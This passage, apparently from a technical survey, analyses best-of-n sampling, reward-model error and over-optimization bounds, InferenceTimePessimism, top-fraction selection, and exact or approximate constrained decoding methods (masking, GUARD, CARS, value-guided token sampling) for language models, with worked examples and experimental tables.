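An example from the same paper shows how best-of-n can do worse than this limit requires. About 90% of the time, the base model gives an ordinary response, with true reward 0. 10% of the time it gives a good response, with true reward 1, and one time in 2,000 it gives a flawed response, with true reward 0.68. The reward model scores the ordinary response correctly at 0, the good one at 0.98 and the flawed one at 1. Its mean squared error is 0.0001, so ε is 0.01.

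The table shows the regret relative to always returning the good response.

| n | Chance that all draws are ordinary | Chance of returning the flawed response | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0.5% | 0.348 |
| 60 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 39% | 0.124 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 99% | 0.314 |

The best choice is about 60 draws. The average learned reward keeps rising beyond that point, so the reward model's scores don't show that taking more draws is worse.

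Khalaf and colleagues call the best value of n the hacking threshold and derive an equation for it. Best-of-n gives a response of rank v the density n · v^(n−1), whose derivative with respect to n is v^(n−1) · (1 + n log v). Raising n therefore moves probability from responses ranked below e^(−1/n) to responses ranked above it. At n = 100, the dividing line is the 99th percentile. The threshold is the n at which the true reward gained above the line equals the true reward lost below it. Their algorithm HedgeTune solves this equation numerically from a sample of responses with both learned and true scores. The true scores might come from a stronger model that is too expensive to use on every request.

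They also state a theorem that, whatever the true reward is, its expected value either changes monotonically with n or has exactly one turning point. This holds if the true reward rises with the learned reward's ranking up to some point and falls after it, but not in general. Suppose that responses between the 30th and 90th percentiles of the learned reward, and those in the top 0.001%, have true reward 1 and all others have 0. The expected true reward is then 0.60 at n = 1, 0.72 at n = 2, 0.001 at n = 100 and above 0.99 at n = 1,000,000, so it has two turning points.

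In their experiments, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, and reward models with 44 million parameters learned from its preferences. With 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, the true reward in some runs rose with n and then fell. A more artificial test used 60,000 responses to one prompt and reversed the relation between learned and true reward for only the top 5% of responses. In that test, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onward.

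### The best-of-n bound, term by term

For rewards in general, Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n has a regret of at most a constant times

R_max · C_avg · log(R_max/ε) / n + √(n · ε²),

provided that n is at least about C_avg · log(R_max/ε).

The proof compares best-of-n with a rejection sampler that targets π_c using the same n draws. In every batch, the best-of-n response has a learned reward at least as high as the sampler's, which leaves two losses to account for.

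The first term bounds the reward lost because the sampler does not match π_c exactly. The probability it misses is at most the coverage tail of π_c at the sampler's cutoff M, which is at most C_avg/M. Each unit of missed probability lowers the expected reward by at most R_max. With n draws, M can be about n divided by a logarithm. A larger batch can therefore reproduce more of π_c, and the term shrinks as 1/n, up to the logarithm.

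The second term is the error of the learned reward on the responses that best-of-n returns. The selection limit caps the average coverage of these responses at n, so the Cauchy–Schwarz bound gives √(n · ε²). This term grows with n because selection favors responses that the base model rarely generates, where the reward model may be wrong.

For R_max = 1, C_avg = 16 and ε = 0.01, the regret bound scales as 16/n + 0.01 · √n, ignoring constants and logarithms. This sum is 0.39 at n = 50, falls to a minimum of 0.22 at n = 217, and rises to 0.33 at n = 1,000. At n = 10,000 it reaches 1 and is uninformative, since regret cannot exceed 1. In general, the best n is of order (C_avg/ε)^(2/3), and the regret bound there is of order (C_avg · ε²)^(1/3).

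Improving the reward model therefore lowers the best-of-n bound by a smaller factor than it lowers the unavoidable regret. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 cuts the unavoidable regret tenfold but lowers the bound only from 0.22 to 0.048.

A better proof could not remove this slower rate, because for every n the paper constructs a problem with modest average coverage in which best-of-n has regret of order ε^(2/3), up to logarithms. The base model gives response i (for i = 1, 2, 3, …) probability 3/4^i, and π_c gives it probability 1/2^i up to some large i, after which the density ratio stays constant. If the cutoff is at i = 30, C_avg is only 11, although C_∞ is about a billion. The chance that a response from π_c has a density ratio above M falls only as 1/M, so n draws miss a share of π_c of order 1/n. With many draws, the regret comes instead from a response with base probability about 1/n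 that the reward model overrates by about √n · ε. Best-of-n has a good chance of drawing that response and always returns it when it does.

### Why bounded worst-case coverage helps

If C_∞ is finite, the rejection sampler can use it as the cutoff. It then fails only by rejecting all n draws, and the chance of that falls exponentially in n. The bound becomes a constant times

R_max · exp(−n/C_∞) + √(n · ε²).

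With about C_∞ · log(R_max/ε) draws, the first term is negligible and the regret is of order √(C_∞ · ε²), up to a logarithmic factor. In the numerical example with C_∞ = 16, this takes 74 draws, and the regret is 0.10 instead of 0.22.

Under a hard constraint, C_∞ equals C_avg, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n performs nearly as well as any algorithm can. This includes tasks where an answer is either right or wrong and π_c is the base model conditioned on a right answer. But in the construction with numbered responses, C_∞ is so large that the bound is useless.

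### InferenceTimePessimism

In best-of-n, a single number determines both how much the system searches and how far it trusts the reward model. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It samples from the distribution that maximizes

E_π[r̂(y)] − (β/2) · (C_avg(π) − 1).

The penalty is the chi-squared divergence in the convention with the factor ½. Setting the derivative with respect to the density ratio w to zero gives

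w(y) = max((r̂(y) − λ)/β, 0),

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Responses that score below λ get no probability, and above λ the density ratio rises in proportion to the score.

The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Draw n responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the value λ̂ for which the average of max((r̂(y) − λ̂)/β, 0) over these responses is 1. Sorting the scores makes this fast.
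3. Draw another n responses and examine them in order. Accept each one with probability w(y)/M, where w uses λ̂ and M = (R_max − λ̂)/β, and return the first accepted response.
4. If none is accepted, return one more draw from the base model.

No score exceeds R_max, so w(y)/M never exceeds 1, and the cutoff at M leaves the target unchanged. The only truncation comes from the limit of n draws.

The number of draws stays manageable because the density ratio w grows at most linearly in 1/β. For the exact target, λ is at least −β, so w is at most R_max/β + 1. Under the usual KL penalty, the density ratio is exp(r̂(y)/β)/Z, which can grow exponentially in 1/β. It comes close to exp(R_max/β) if high-scoring responses are so rare that Z stays near 1. At R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, the two limits are 21 and about 485 million, although the two penalties give different targets at the same β.

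The chi-squared penalty also cancels the error that comes from overrated responses. Let Ĉ be the average coverage of the algorithm's target. The regret of this target is the sum of three gaps:

- The true reward of π_c exceeds its learned reward by at most √(C_avg · ε²).
- The learned reward of π_c exceeds the target's by at most (β/2) · (C_avg − Ĉ), because the target maximizes the penalized objective.
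- The learned reward of the target exceeds its true reward by at most √(Ĉ · ε²), which is at most (β/2) · Ĉ + ε²/(2β).

Ĉ cancels in the sum. Choosing β = ε/√C_avg then gives a regret of at most 2 · √(C_avg · ε²), which matches the unavoidable loss up to a constant. Huang and colleagues show that estimating λ and stopping after n draws preserve this rate if n is at least of order R_max/β = R_max · √C_avg/ε, times a logarithmic factor.

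The table compares the two methods for R_max = 1 and C_avg = 16. It again ignores logarithms, and for best-of-n also constants.

| ε | Best-of-n: best n | Best-of-n: regret | InferenceTimePessimism: draws | InferenceTimePessimism: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 217 | 0.22 | 400 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 1,008 | 0.048 | 4,000 | 0.008 |
| 0.0001 | 4,678 | 0.010 | 40,000 | 0.0008 |

Lower regret unavoidably takes more draws. Huang and colleagues prove that when the number of draws n is below about 1/ε, any algorithm in the sample-and-evaluate framework has regret of order 1/n on some problem with modest average coverage. Reaching regret of order ε therefore takes at least about 1/ε draws, and the number InferenceTimePessimism requires scales with ε in the same way.

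In the example with the flawed response, β = ε/√C_avg is 0.0032 and λ is 0.946. The density ratio is 9.9 for the good response and 17 for the flawed one, so the target returns the flawed response 0.85% of the time. The regret is 0.003, compared with 0.011 for best-of-n at its best setting and 0.314 at n = 10,000.

For a fixed β, the regret bound of InferenceTimePessimism holds for every sufficiently large n, a property that Huang and colleagues call scaling-monotonic. Performance can still decline as n grows if it starts out better than the bound guarantees. Choosing β well requires some idea of ε and C_avg, which are usually unknown. Best-of-n cannot reach the better rate in general even if both are known.

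### Experiments with right-or-wrong rewards

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K (grade-school math problems), the harder MATH dataset, and college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. They generated about 20,000 responses per question from each base model and resampled batches from these responses. They scored the responses with four reward models, ranging in size from OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters, to ARMO-RM.

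The table shows a selection of the results for 8,192 draws, as percentage changes relative to the base model's accuracy.

| Base model and task | Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | ARMO-RM | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Mini, MATH | ARMO-RM | +21.7% | +26.7% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
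| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | ARMO-RM | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | OASST | −20.1% | +10.3% |

With the weak reward model, best-of-8,192 often did worse than a single draw, and InferenceTimePessimism prevented most of the damage. With ARMO-RM, the order was sometimes reversed. The gap of ten percentage points for Mistral-7B on GSM8K is much larger than the reported errors of about two points, but many of the other differences are not statistically significant.

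This comparison somewhat favors InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers picked the best β for it but did not tune n for best-of-n. With a well-tuned n, they found that the two methods performed similarly. That agrees with their theory, since every answer in these tasks is either right or wrong, which makes C_∞ equal to C_avg.

ARMO-RM's results also show that mean squared error can miss whether a reward model scores a correct answer highest. On one closely examined GSM8K question, the highest-scoring answer was correct. In that case, drawing more samples can only improve best-of-n, and a penalty against rare responses is counterproductive.

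### The same question for win rate

In March 2026, Sriraman and Block reached a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n by changing both the goal and the measure of error. Their goal is the win rate against the base model, judged by the true reward. They measure error with the pairwise error ε_pw, the average rate at which the reward model misjudges a comparison between two random base-model responses. A reversed comparison counts as 1, and a tie under only one of the two rewards counts as ½.

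They made this choice for two reasons. First, multiplying a reward model's scores by ten changes its squared error but not what best-of-n returns. Second, reward models for open-ended tasks usually learn from comparisons, so a true numerical reward may not exist beyond the ranking it implies.

If C_avg is finite, their bound on the win-rate regret of best-of-n becomes, apart from logarithms and constants,

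C_avg/n + n · ε_pw.

The first term has the same origin as before. The second is linear in n because selection makes any response at most n times as likely, so misjudged comparisons become at most n times as frequent. The best n is √(C_avg/ε_pw), which gives a regret of order √(C_avg · ε_pw). For C_avg = 16 and ε_pw = 0.0001, this is 400 draws and a regret of 0.08, the same as for InferenceTimePessimism at ε² = 0.0001.

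The full bound replaces C_avg/n with the E_M divergence, which is the part of π_c that exceeds M times the base model's probability, where M is n divided by a logarithm. No other algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Sriraman and Block prove that for any algorithm, there is a problem on which its regret is at least a constant times the minimum of M · ε_pw + E_M over M. To prove this, they find a set of responses that both the base model and the algorithm rarely return, raise the true reward on that set, and choose a π_c that favors it. They also show that some problems require about M draws even if the reward model is perfect and the density ratio of π_c to the base model never exceeds M.

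These bounds describe how regret scales, but they are too loose to set n in practice. A reward model that ranks 99% of pairs correctly has a pairwise error of 0.01, so the second term reaches 1 at n = 100. The worst case assumes the errors are concentrated on the responses that selection favors, which may not be true of a real reward model.

### Choosing at random from the top of the batch

Best-of-n can still choose overrated responses when win rate is the goal, so n has to be tuned here too. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a variant that replaces the chi-squared penalty with one based on the E_M divergence:

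maximize E_π[r̂(y)] − R_max · E_M(π‖π_ref).

The solution is the base model conditioned on a score in the top 1/M. Moving probability to a higher-scoring response gains at most R_max per unit, and the penalty for exceeding M times that response's base probability is R_max per unit. No density ratio therefore has to exceed M, so the solution gives the highest-scoring responses a ratio of M until all the probability is assigned.

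In practice, the system draws n responses and returns one at random from the n/M (rounded up) with the highest scores. With M = 20 and n = 1,000, it picks from the top 50. The density ratio never exceeds M, however large n becomes. The win-rate regret is at most a constant times E_M + M · ε_pw + 1/n. Extra draws only make the estimate of the top 1/M more accurate. If n is no larger than M, the rule is ordinary best-of-n.

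In the example with the flawed response, the system with M = 10 returns that response 0.5% of the time, however many draws it makes. M still has to be tuned, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the dominant method where extra draws don't have to be safe. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it does not test the variant with real reward models.

They also prove that InferenceTimePessimism's target can have a win-rate regret larger than the variant's by any chosen factor, even with the best β. Their proof uses three kinds of response. In one example, the base model gives an ordinary response 98% of the time, a good one 1.99% of the time and a terrible one 0.01% of the time, and the learned scores are 0, 0.25 and 1 respectively. With M = 50, the variant returns the terrible response 0.5% of the time. InferenceTimePessimism's target makes the density ratio proportional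 to how far the score exceeds λ, so the terrible response gets at least four times the density ratio of the good one. Even with the best β, it returns the terrible response 2% of the time, and its regret is about four times the variant's.

### What the two papers disagree about

The theorems do not contradict each other. The chi-squared target is optimal in the worst case for expected reward, but another method can do better on a particular problem. In the last example, only the order of the true rewards affects the win rate, so we can set them to 0.001 for the ordinary response, 0.25 for the good one and 0 for the terrible one, which makes ε about 0.01. With β = ε/√C_avg, the chi-squared target loses 0.014 in expected reward compared with always returning the good response, well within its guarantee of 0.14.

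Verdicts on best-of-n differ mostly because the error measures allow different mistakes. A small squared error allows a moderate mistake on a moderately rare response. With ε = 0.01, a response with base probability 1/217 can be overrated by 0.15, and this kind of mistake limits best-of-n to the slower rate. Pairwise error measures how often comparisons go wrong, regardless of the size of the mistake. Moving the same response from the middle of the ranking to the top would add about 0.005 to ε_pw, 50 times the 0.0001 in the example above.

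Neither pairwise error nor squared error bounds the other. If the learned reward is ten times the true reward, its pairwise error is zero but its squared error can be large. Conversely, Sriraman and Block describe a case in which many responses have nearly equal true rewards, so a little noise in the scores puts many pairs in the wrong order. The pairwise error is then large while the squared error is tiny. They also prove that a small pairwise error cannot guarantee a high expected reward if rewards are unbounded, because a ranking contains no information about how much reward is lost when a response is misranked.

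For pass/fail rewards, the two goals are the same. If the base model succeeds with probability p and the algorithm with probability s, the win rate is ½ + (s − p)/2, so raising s also raises the win rate. Both papers conclude that well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal in this case, and they find that it performs worse when n is too large.

Whether win rate or expected reward is the better goal for graded rewards depends on the application. Win rate counts a narrow loss and a disaster equally, which is reasonable for ranking chatbots but not for an agent whose worst outputs cause most of the harm. Expected reward accounts for severity, but it requires a numerical scale that preference data may not supply.

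Evaluations often measure win rate against a strong outside model instead of the base model. Sriraman and Block extend their results to this case, but the error term grows by a factor of L, the largest density ratio of the outside model to the base model. L can be extremely large for long responses, so the extension is informative only if the two models are similar.

Huang and colleagues also describe tuned best-of-n and InferenceTimePessimism as similar, while Sriraman and Block write that, in the same experiments, tuned best-of-n mostly did better in either accuracy or the number of draws. Right-or-wrong tasks cannot resolve this disagreement, because both theories predict that best-of-n will do well on them. Huang and colleagues suggest scoring whole proofs instead of final answers, since C_∞ should then be much larger than C_avg. They ran one test with graded rewards, using 128 questions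 from the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, but the results were too noisy to separate the two methods.

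## Rare constraints and sampling from a better proposal

With a pass/fail check that never errs, no response is overrated, but sampling still takes many draws when few responses pass. If one base-model response in a million meets a constraint, exact sampling takes at least a million draws on average, whatever rule chooses among complete responses. At 1,000 responses per second, that is about 17 minutes per answer. A method that needs fewer draws has to sample from a distribution other than the base model's.

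### Forcing allowed tokens

Of these methods, token masking takes the least computation. For many constraints, such as the grammar of JSON, a data format, a parser can list the tokens that may come next. At each step, the system sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, note that commercial services such as OpenAI's API widely use this kind of decoding. Masking discards no draws, although a response can still fail by opening brackets until it reaches the length limit.

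Masking draws from the wrong distribution because it doesn't account for how likely each allowed token is to lead to a valid ending. Suppose a response has two tokens. The base model starts with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time, and the constraint allows either. The second token must be X, which the base model writes with probability 1 in 10 million after A and 91 in 10 million after B.

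| Response | Base model | Target | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then X | 0.00000009 | 9% | 90% |
| B, then X | 0.00000091 | 91% | 10% |
| All others | 0.999999 | 0% | 0% |

The two valid responses together have a base probability of one in a million. Most of that probability comes from the response starting with B, but masking picks A 90% of the time and then forces X.

The correct rule multiplies the base model's probability for each token by h(prefix with the token)/h(prefix), where h is the chance that the base model completes a prefix validly. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives this from Bayes' rule. In the example, B gets 0.1 · 0.0000091/0.000001 = 0.91, which is the correct probability. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that masking is exact only if h is the same for every allowed token. They also show that computing h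 exactly is intractable for general grammars, even if the base model chooses each token independently.

Kim and colleagues prove a related limit on all models that generate one token at a time. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, then for some base model and some easily checked constraint, no efficient model of this kind matches the target exactly. Their constraint requires a logic puzzle followed by a correct solution. A model that matched the target would give unsolvable puzzles zero probability, so one could tell from its probabilities which puzzles have a solution.

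The size of the distortion varies a lot. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the target's divergence from the masked distribution ranged from 0.006 to 0.52 nats for Mistral-7B on 14 small grammars for formulas over binary numbers. With Qwen3-8B, Nie and colleagues found total variation errors of 0.17 to 0.68 on JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings. On sequences of 16 balanced brackets, which the model produced about once in ten million attempts, the error was 0.996. A second experiment in the same paper gives 0.42 for the same brackets, so these figures depend heavily on the setup.

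### Measuring the cost from the proposal

The masked distribution can serve as a proposal, even though it is wrong as a final output. Rejection sampling works the same way with any proposal q that can produce every response the target can produce. The expected number of draws is then the largest value of π\*(y)/q(y), which replaces the density ratio to the base model, and the relevant distance is KL(π\*‖q).

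In the two-token example with masking as the proposal, the ratio is 0.1 for the response starting with A and 9.1 for the one starting with B. The sampler accepts every response that starts with B and 1.1% of those that start with A. The accepted responses follow the target exactly, and each takes 9.1 draws on average instead of a million. The target is 1.8 nats from this proposal, compared with 13.8 nats from the base model. Researchers use the same principle to estimate the probability of rare harms by sampling from an altered model that causes them more often.

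For longer responses, correcting exactly for masking can again take a lot of compute. The weight π_ref(y)/q(y) is the product, over all positions, of the total probability that the base model gives to allowed tokens. This product can vary greatly between responses, and its largest value is usually unknown.

### GUARD: training the proposal

Kim and colleagues' method, GUARD, instead trains a proposal by fine-tuning a copy of the base model toward the target. It then samples from the copy until a response meets the constraint. Every output therefore meets the constraint, but the output distribution only approximates the target because GUARD does not correct for the remaining difference between the proposal and the target.

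Let α_q be the probability that a draw from the proposal q passes, and let q_A be the distribution of the accepted responses. For every acceptable response, q(y) = α_q · q_A(y), so

log(π\*(y)/q(y)) = log(π\*(y)/q_A(y)) + log(1/α_q).

Averaging over responses from the target gives

KL(π\*‖q) = KL(π\*‖q_A) + log(1/α_q).

The first term on the right is the quality loss, the divergence of the target from GUARD's output. The second is the negative log of the acceptance rate. If the proposal is the base model, the quality loss is zero and the acceptance rate is exp(−KL), as before. With masking in the two-token example, every draw passes, so the whole 1.8 nats is quality loss.

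Neither term can be negative, so training that reduces KL(π\*‖q) limits both. GUARD takes at most exp(KL(π\*‖q)) draws on average, whereas exact sampling from the same proposal takes at least that many.

The obvious way to train the proposal is to filter base-model responses and fine-tune on those that pass. This wastes most of the draws when the constraint is rare. Kim and colleagues draw from the current proposal instead, and weight each acceptable response by π\*(y)/q(y). This gives an estimate of the gradient of KL(π\*‖q), by the identity

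∇KL(π\*‖q) = −E_q[(π\*(y)/q(y)) · ∇log q(y)].

Responses that fail have weight zero. As the proposal improves, more of its responses pass, so each training step has more usable examples.

Hardly any draws pass at the start, so the first training samples come from prompting the base model. For the constraint that a text must contain "amazing", Kim and colleagues instructed the base model to use the word, drew 10,000 texts and fine-tuned on those that passed. They then continued training without the instruction.

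The table gives their results for the two constraints described earlier. The similarity rows show how alike the outputs are on average, so a higher value means less variety.

| | Text containing "amazing" | Story with a joyful ending |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate of the base model | 0.23% | 0.5% |
| Acceptance rate after training | 41.6% | 30.6% |
| Draws per accepted text, before and after | 435 and 2.4 | 200 and 3.3 |
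| Draws used in training | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Similarity, ideal target | 0.365 | 0.876 |
| Similarity, GUARD | 0.372 | 0.868 |
| Similarity, prompting and filtering only | 0.488 | 0.956 |

Prompting alone also raised the acceptance rate, but it reduced variety and tended to put "amazing" near the beginning of the text.

For the "amazing" constraint, GUARD's quality loss was 0.633 nats, far below the base model's 6.1 nats. A target text is still about 1.9 times less likely under GUARD than under the target distribution, on a geometric average. Kim and colleagues also tested a sampler that forces "amazing" as the thirtieth and last token if the word has not appeared by then. The target's divergence from this sampler was 6.06 nats, almost the same as from the base model. Texts in which the word appears earlier are no more likely than under the base model, and nearly every output ends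 with a forced "amazing".

Training GUARD took 800,000 draws, which at 435 draws per text could have produced about 1,840 exact samples from the base model. GUARD therefore saves draws only if an application needs more texts than that, even ignoring the gradient computations. For the stories, the threshold is about 7,600 texts.

The quality loss is also hard to measure for very rare constraints. Kim and colleagues estimated it from the acceptable texts among a million base-model draws, about 2,300 with "amazing" and 5,000 with joyful endings. For a one-in-a-million constraint, the same number of draws would yield about one acceptable text. Quasi-rejection sampling and Metropolis–Hastings can get closer to the target with more draws, but they too are approximate.

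### Recording failed prefixes

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (CARS; Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) presents an exact method for constraints that a parser can check early. The method needs no training and improves the proposal while sampling from it.

1. Draw a response from the base model, excluding all prefixes recorded as invalid. At the start there are none.
2. Return the response if it is valid.
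3. Whether or not it is valid, go through it token by token up to the first violation. At each position, record every next token that the grammar forbids.
4. Subtract the probability of the newly excluded responses from the prefixes that lead to them, so that a token leading mostly to dead ends becomes less likely.

Let ρ be the total base probability of the responses not yet excluded. The proposal gives each such response y probability π_ref(y)/ρ. CARS never excludes a valid response, so valid responses keep their relative probabilities and the accepted ones follow the target exactly. The quality loss in GUARD's identity is therefore always zero. The acceptance rate is the base model's rate divided by ρ, so it rises as ρ falls.

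In the two-token example, the first draw probably starts with A and fails. CARS then excludes every continuation of A except X, which reduces the probability of responses starting with A from 0.9 to 0.00000009. The second draw almost certainly starts with B and also fails, after which no invalid responses remain. Every draw from the third onward is then an exact sample from the target.

An older method, adaptive rejection sampling, excludes only the prefix that failed, so it rules out much less after each failure. Parys and colleagues illustrate this with a grammar for sums such as 1+0+1. With their example probabilities, after the failed draw 0++, the older method excludes 9% of the base model's probability, while CARS excludes 64%. In one program-writing task, a single check of the first position excluded all but one of the model's 128,256 tokens.

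The table shows how many draws Llama-3.1-8B needed to produce 100 valid outputs. The test files are inputs for finding software bugs, and their prompts did not include the grammar. For the acrylates, the figure for plain rejection is an extrapolation.

| Task | Plain rejection | Adaptive rejection | CARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON test files | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | 130 |
| XML test files | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | 440 |
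| Molecules: acrylates | 2,100 | 871 | 277 |
| Molecules: chain extenders | 105 | 106 | 108 |

CARS helps most when the base model usually fails and the grammar allows only a few tokens at each position. It gains nothing on chain extenders, where plain rejection already accepts nearly every draw. For SQL queries, it reduced draws per question from 2.06 to 1.11. Its queries gave the right answer 57.8% of the time, compared with 52.5% for masking, so preserving the model's distribution also improved accuracy.

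The savings build up over many draws for the same prompt, so a system that needs only one response saves less. In a small test by Özgü and colleagues, CARS still rejected 44–62% of its attempts. The record of excluded prefixes typically takes about 430 megabytes of memory, but it took 285 gigabytes in one planning task. A system can stop adding to the record at any point without losing exactness.

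### Constraints that show only at the end

CARS saves little when violations appear late. If a text must end with "amazing", almost any 29-token beginning can still meet the requirement, so a failed draw rules out only endings that follow that exact beginning. CARS also did poorly when Parys and colleagues required database test files to contain a timeout setting that the model almost never writes. Plain rejection accepted none of 2,000 attempts, and CARS accepted fewer than 0.1%.

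Some constraints can be checked only on a complete response, such as whether a classifier rates a story's ending as joyful or whether a program passes its tests. A trained proposal can still help with these, but training it requires successful examples. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) trained a theorem prover toward its own output distribution filtered by the proof checker Lean. It generated about 102,000 proofs for roughly 10,000 problems, about ten per problem, and used only problems already known to be solvable. If the model solved a problem only once in a million attempts, ten proofs would almost never include a correct one.

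A prompt can supply the first examples only if it raises the success rate enough. Getting 100 successes from 10,000 prompted draws requires raising a one-in-a-million rate to 1%, a ten-thousandfold increase. Without such a prompt, even one example takes about a million draws from the base model.

Corrections to masking that use less compute can have the same problem. Özgü and colleagues train a small model on 1,000 base-model responses per grammar to predict from the parser's state whether a response will end up valid. A simple version runs at about the speed of masking and reduces the average divergence over their 14 grammars from 0.16 to 0.04 nats. If only one in a million base-model responses satisfied the constraint, however, all 1,000 training responses would almost certainly be invalid.

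Dang and colleagues don't need successful examples. They train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler kind of sequence model, to imitate the base model's ordinary responses. They can calculate the simpler model's chance of a valid completion exactly, and they use that probability to choose tokens. The quality of the proposal is limited by how well the simpler model imitates the base model. The method also works only for constraints that a checker with a fixed number of internal states can verify, which include required keywords and many data formats but not the correctness of a proof.

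## Guiding generation token by token

Most of the methods so far evaluate a response only once it is complete. A system that can predict how a partial response will turn out can instead steer the base model during generation. With perfect predictions, the number of token draws grows in proportion to the length of the response, even where selecting among complete responses takes exponentially many draws. Errors in real predictions can build up over a long response.

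### The exact next-token rule

The value of a prefix is the average final weight of the responses the base model would write from it:

V(y_1…y_h) = E_{π_ref}[τ(y) | y_1…y_h].

The value of the empty prefix is Z, and the value of a complete response is its weight τ(y). Under a hard constraint, V is the chance of a valid completion. Summing the target's probabilities over all completions of a prefix gives

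π\*(y_1…y_h) = π_ref(y_1…y_h) · V(y_1…y_h) / Z.

Dividing this by the same expression for the prefix one token shorter gives the next-token rule:

π\*(y_h | y_1…y_{h−1}) = π_ref(y_h | y_1…y_{h−1}) · V(y_1…y_h) / V(y_1…y_{h−1}).

A system therefore samples exactly from the tilted distribution if it multiplies each token's base probability by the value of the prefix extended by that token and renormalizes.

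The method has to sample from these probabilities rather than just take the prefix with the highest value. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with random strings of H bits. A string starting with 0 has reward 1 if its second half is all zeros and 0 otherwise, while every string starting with 1 has reward 2^(1−H/2), which is about 0.000002 at H = 40. Starting with 1 therefore has twice the value of starting with 0. Beam search keeps only the highest-valued prefixes, so at H = 40 it discards every string starting with 0 unless it keeps more than 500,000 prefixes. Sampling from the probabilities starts with 0 a third of the time and then always gets the full reward.

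### Costs that add instead of multiplying

If the system can score every possible next token, it can compute the rule directly. Otherwise it can use rejection sampling for each token, drawing one from the base model and accepting it with probability equal to the value of the extended prefix divided by the highest value of any extension. The expected number of draws is the largest next-token density ratio after that prefix. If this ratio never exceeds C_tok, a response of H tokens takes at most C_tok · H token draws on average.

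Suppose the base model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability at each of H positions, and the only acceptable response is all ones. A prefix of h ones has value 2^−(H−h), and any prefix containing a 0 has value 0. The sampler rejects every 0 and accepts every 1, so each token takes two draws on average. The ratio of target to base probability is at most 2 for each token, but it is 2^H for the whole response. At H = 30, both token-level sampling and rejection sampling of complete responses reach a KL divergence of 20.8 nats, but the first takes an average of 60 token draws and the second about a billion complete responses.

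The per-token ratio can exceed the whole-response ratio C_∞ after a prefix that the target almost never reaches, although Rohatgi and colleagues write that it never does. Suppose half of all responses start with A and the other half with B, and that every A response is acceptable but only one in a million B responses is. C_∞ is then about 2, but the largest ratio after B is a million. This barely affects the average number of draws, because only about one in a million of the target's responses starts with B. In general, the expected number of draws for any one token is the highest extension value, averaged under the base model and divided by Z. This is at most C_∞, so token-level sampling never takes more token draws on average than rejecting complete responses.

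### What the value function costs

The selection limit still applies to token-level sampling, but to each token separately. The sampler can choose well only because the value function provides information about responses the sampler has never drawn.

Without that information, the number of evaluations must again grow in proportion to C. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this for random bit strings, of which a randomly chosen share, 10/C, is good. Good strings have weight C and all others have weight 1, so at least 90% of the target's probability is on good strings. An algorithm that evaluates at most C/40 strings has at most a 25% chance of finding a good one. If it finds none, it behaves as it would if no good strings existed, when the correct output would be the base model. It therefore cannot keep its total variation error to ¼ or less both when good strings exist and when they don't, so it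 needs more than C/40 evaluations.

Computing a perfect value function can be intractable, as it is for general grammars. If the constraint is a logical formula over random bits, even deciding whether the empty prefix has a value above zero means solving the satisfiability problem, which has no known efficient algorithm. Estimating values by letting the base model complete each prefix doesn't help. In the all-ones example with H = 30, only about one in 500 million completions of a prefix with one correct token succeeds.

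In practice, researchers train a network on complete responses from the base model to predict the final weight from a prefix. This saves draws only if the network generalizes to new prefixes, and preferably to new prompts. Process reward models, which score the steps of a solution, serve the same purpose.

### How small errors build up

Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate the effect of errors with strings of the letters a, b and c. The base model picks each letter with probability 1/3. The target excludes c, so it picks a or b with equal probability at every position. The estimated values are too high by a factor of 1 + ε when the prefix ends in a, and correct otherwise. Token-level sampling then picks a with probability (1+ε)/(2+ε).

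With ε = 0.1, this is 52.4% instead of 50%. The difference is small for one letter, but the total variation error over the whole string is 19% at 100 letters, 55% at 1,000 and 98% at 10,000. The error grows as ε · √H until it approaches 100%. Every output still avoids c, so the error matters for faithful sampling but not for finding one acceptable string.

Errors of this size cannot do much worse. If every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, each next-token probability is within a factor of (1+ε)² of the correct one. This limits the KL divergence from the target to 2 · log²(1+ε) per token, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation error over H tokens is at most √H · log(1+ε). For another guided sampler, *ETS* (2026) gives a bound that grows linearly with the number of guidance steps.

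In a second example, the base model writes random bits, and the target weights each response by e raised to its number of ones, which makes each bit a 1 with probability 73%. The estimate for each prefix is the true value of the prefix one token shorter. This estimate is always within a factor of 2 of the correct value, but it is the same for both choices of the next bit, so token-level sampling produces the same distribution as the base model. That distribution diverges from the target by 0.12 nats per token, or 120 nats over 1,000 tokens.

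Errors do not build up if the estimates are consistent, meaning that each prefix's estimated value equals the average estimated value of its extensions under the base model. The estimates are then the exact values for a slightly different target, and the sampler draws from that target. With errors of up to 10% in the estimates, the total variation error is at most about 10% at any length. Estimates derived from the ratio between a trained model's probabilities and the base model's are always consistent, but values that a network predicts directly generally aren't.

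### VGB: a random walk that can go back

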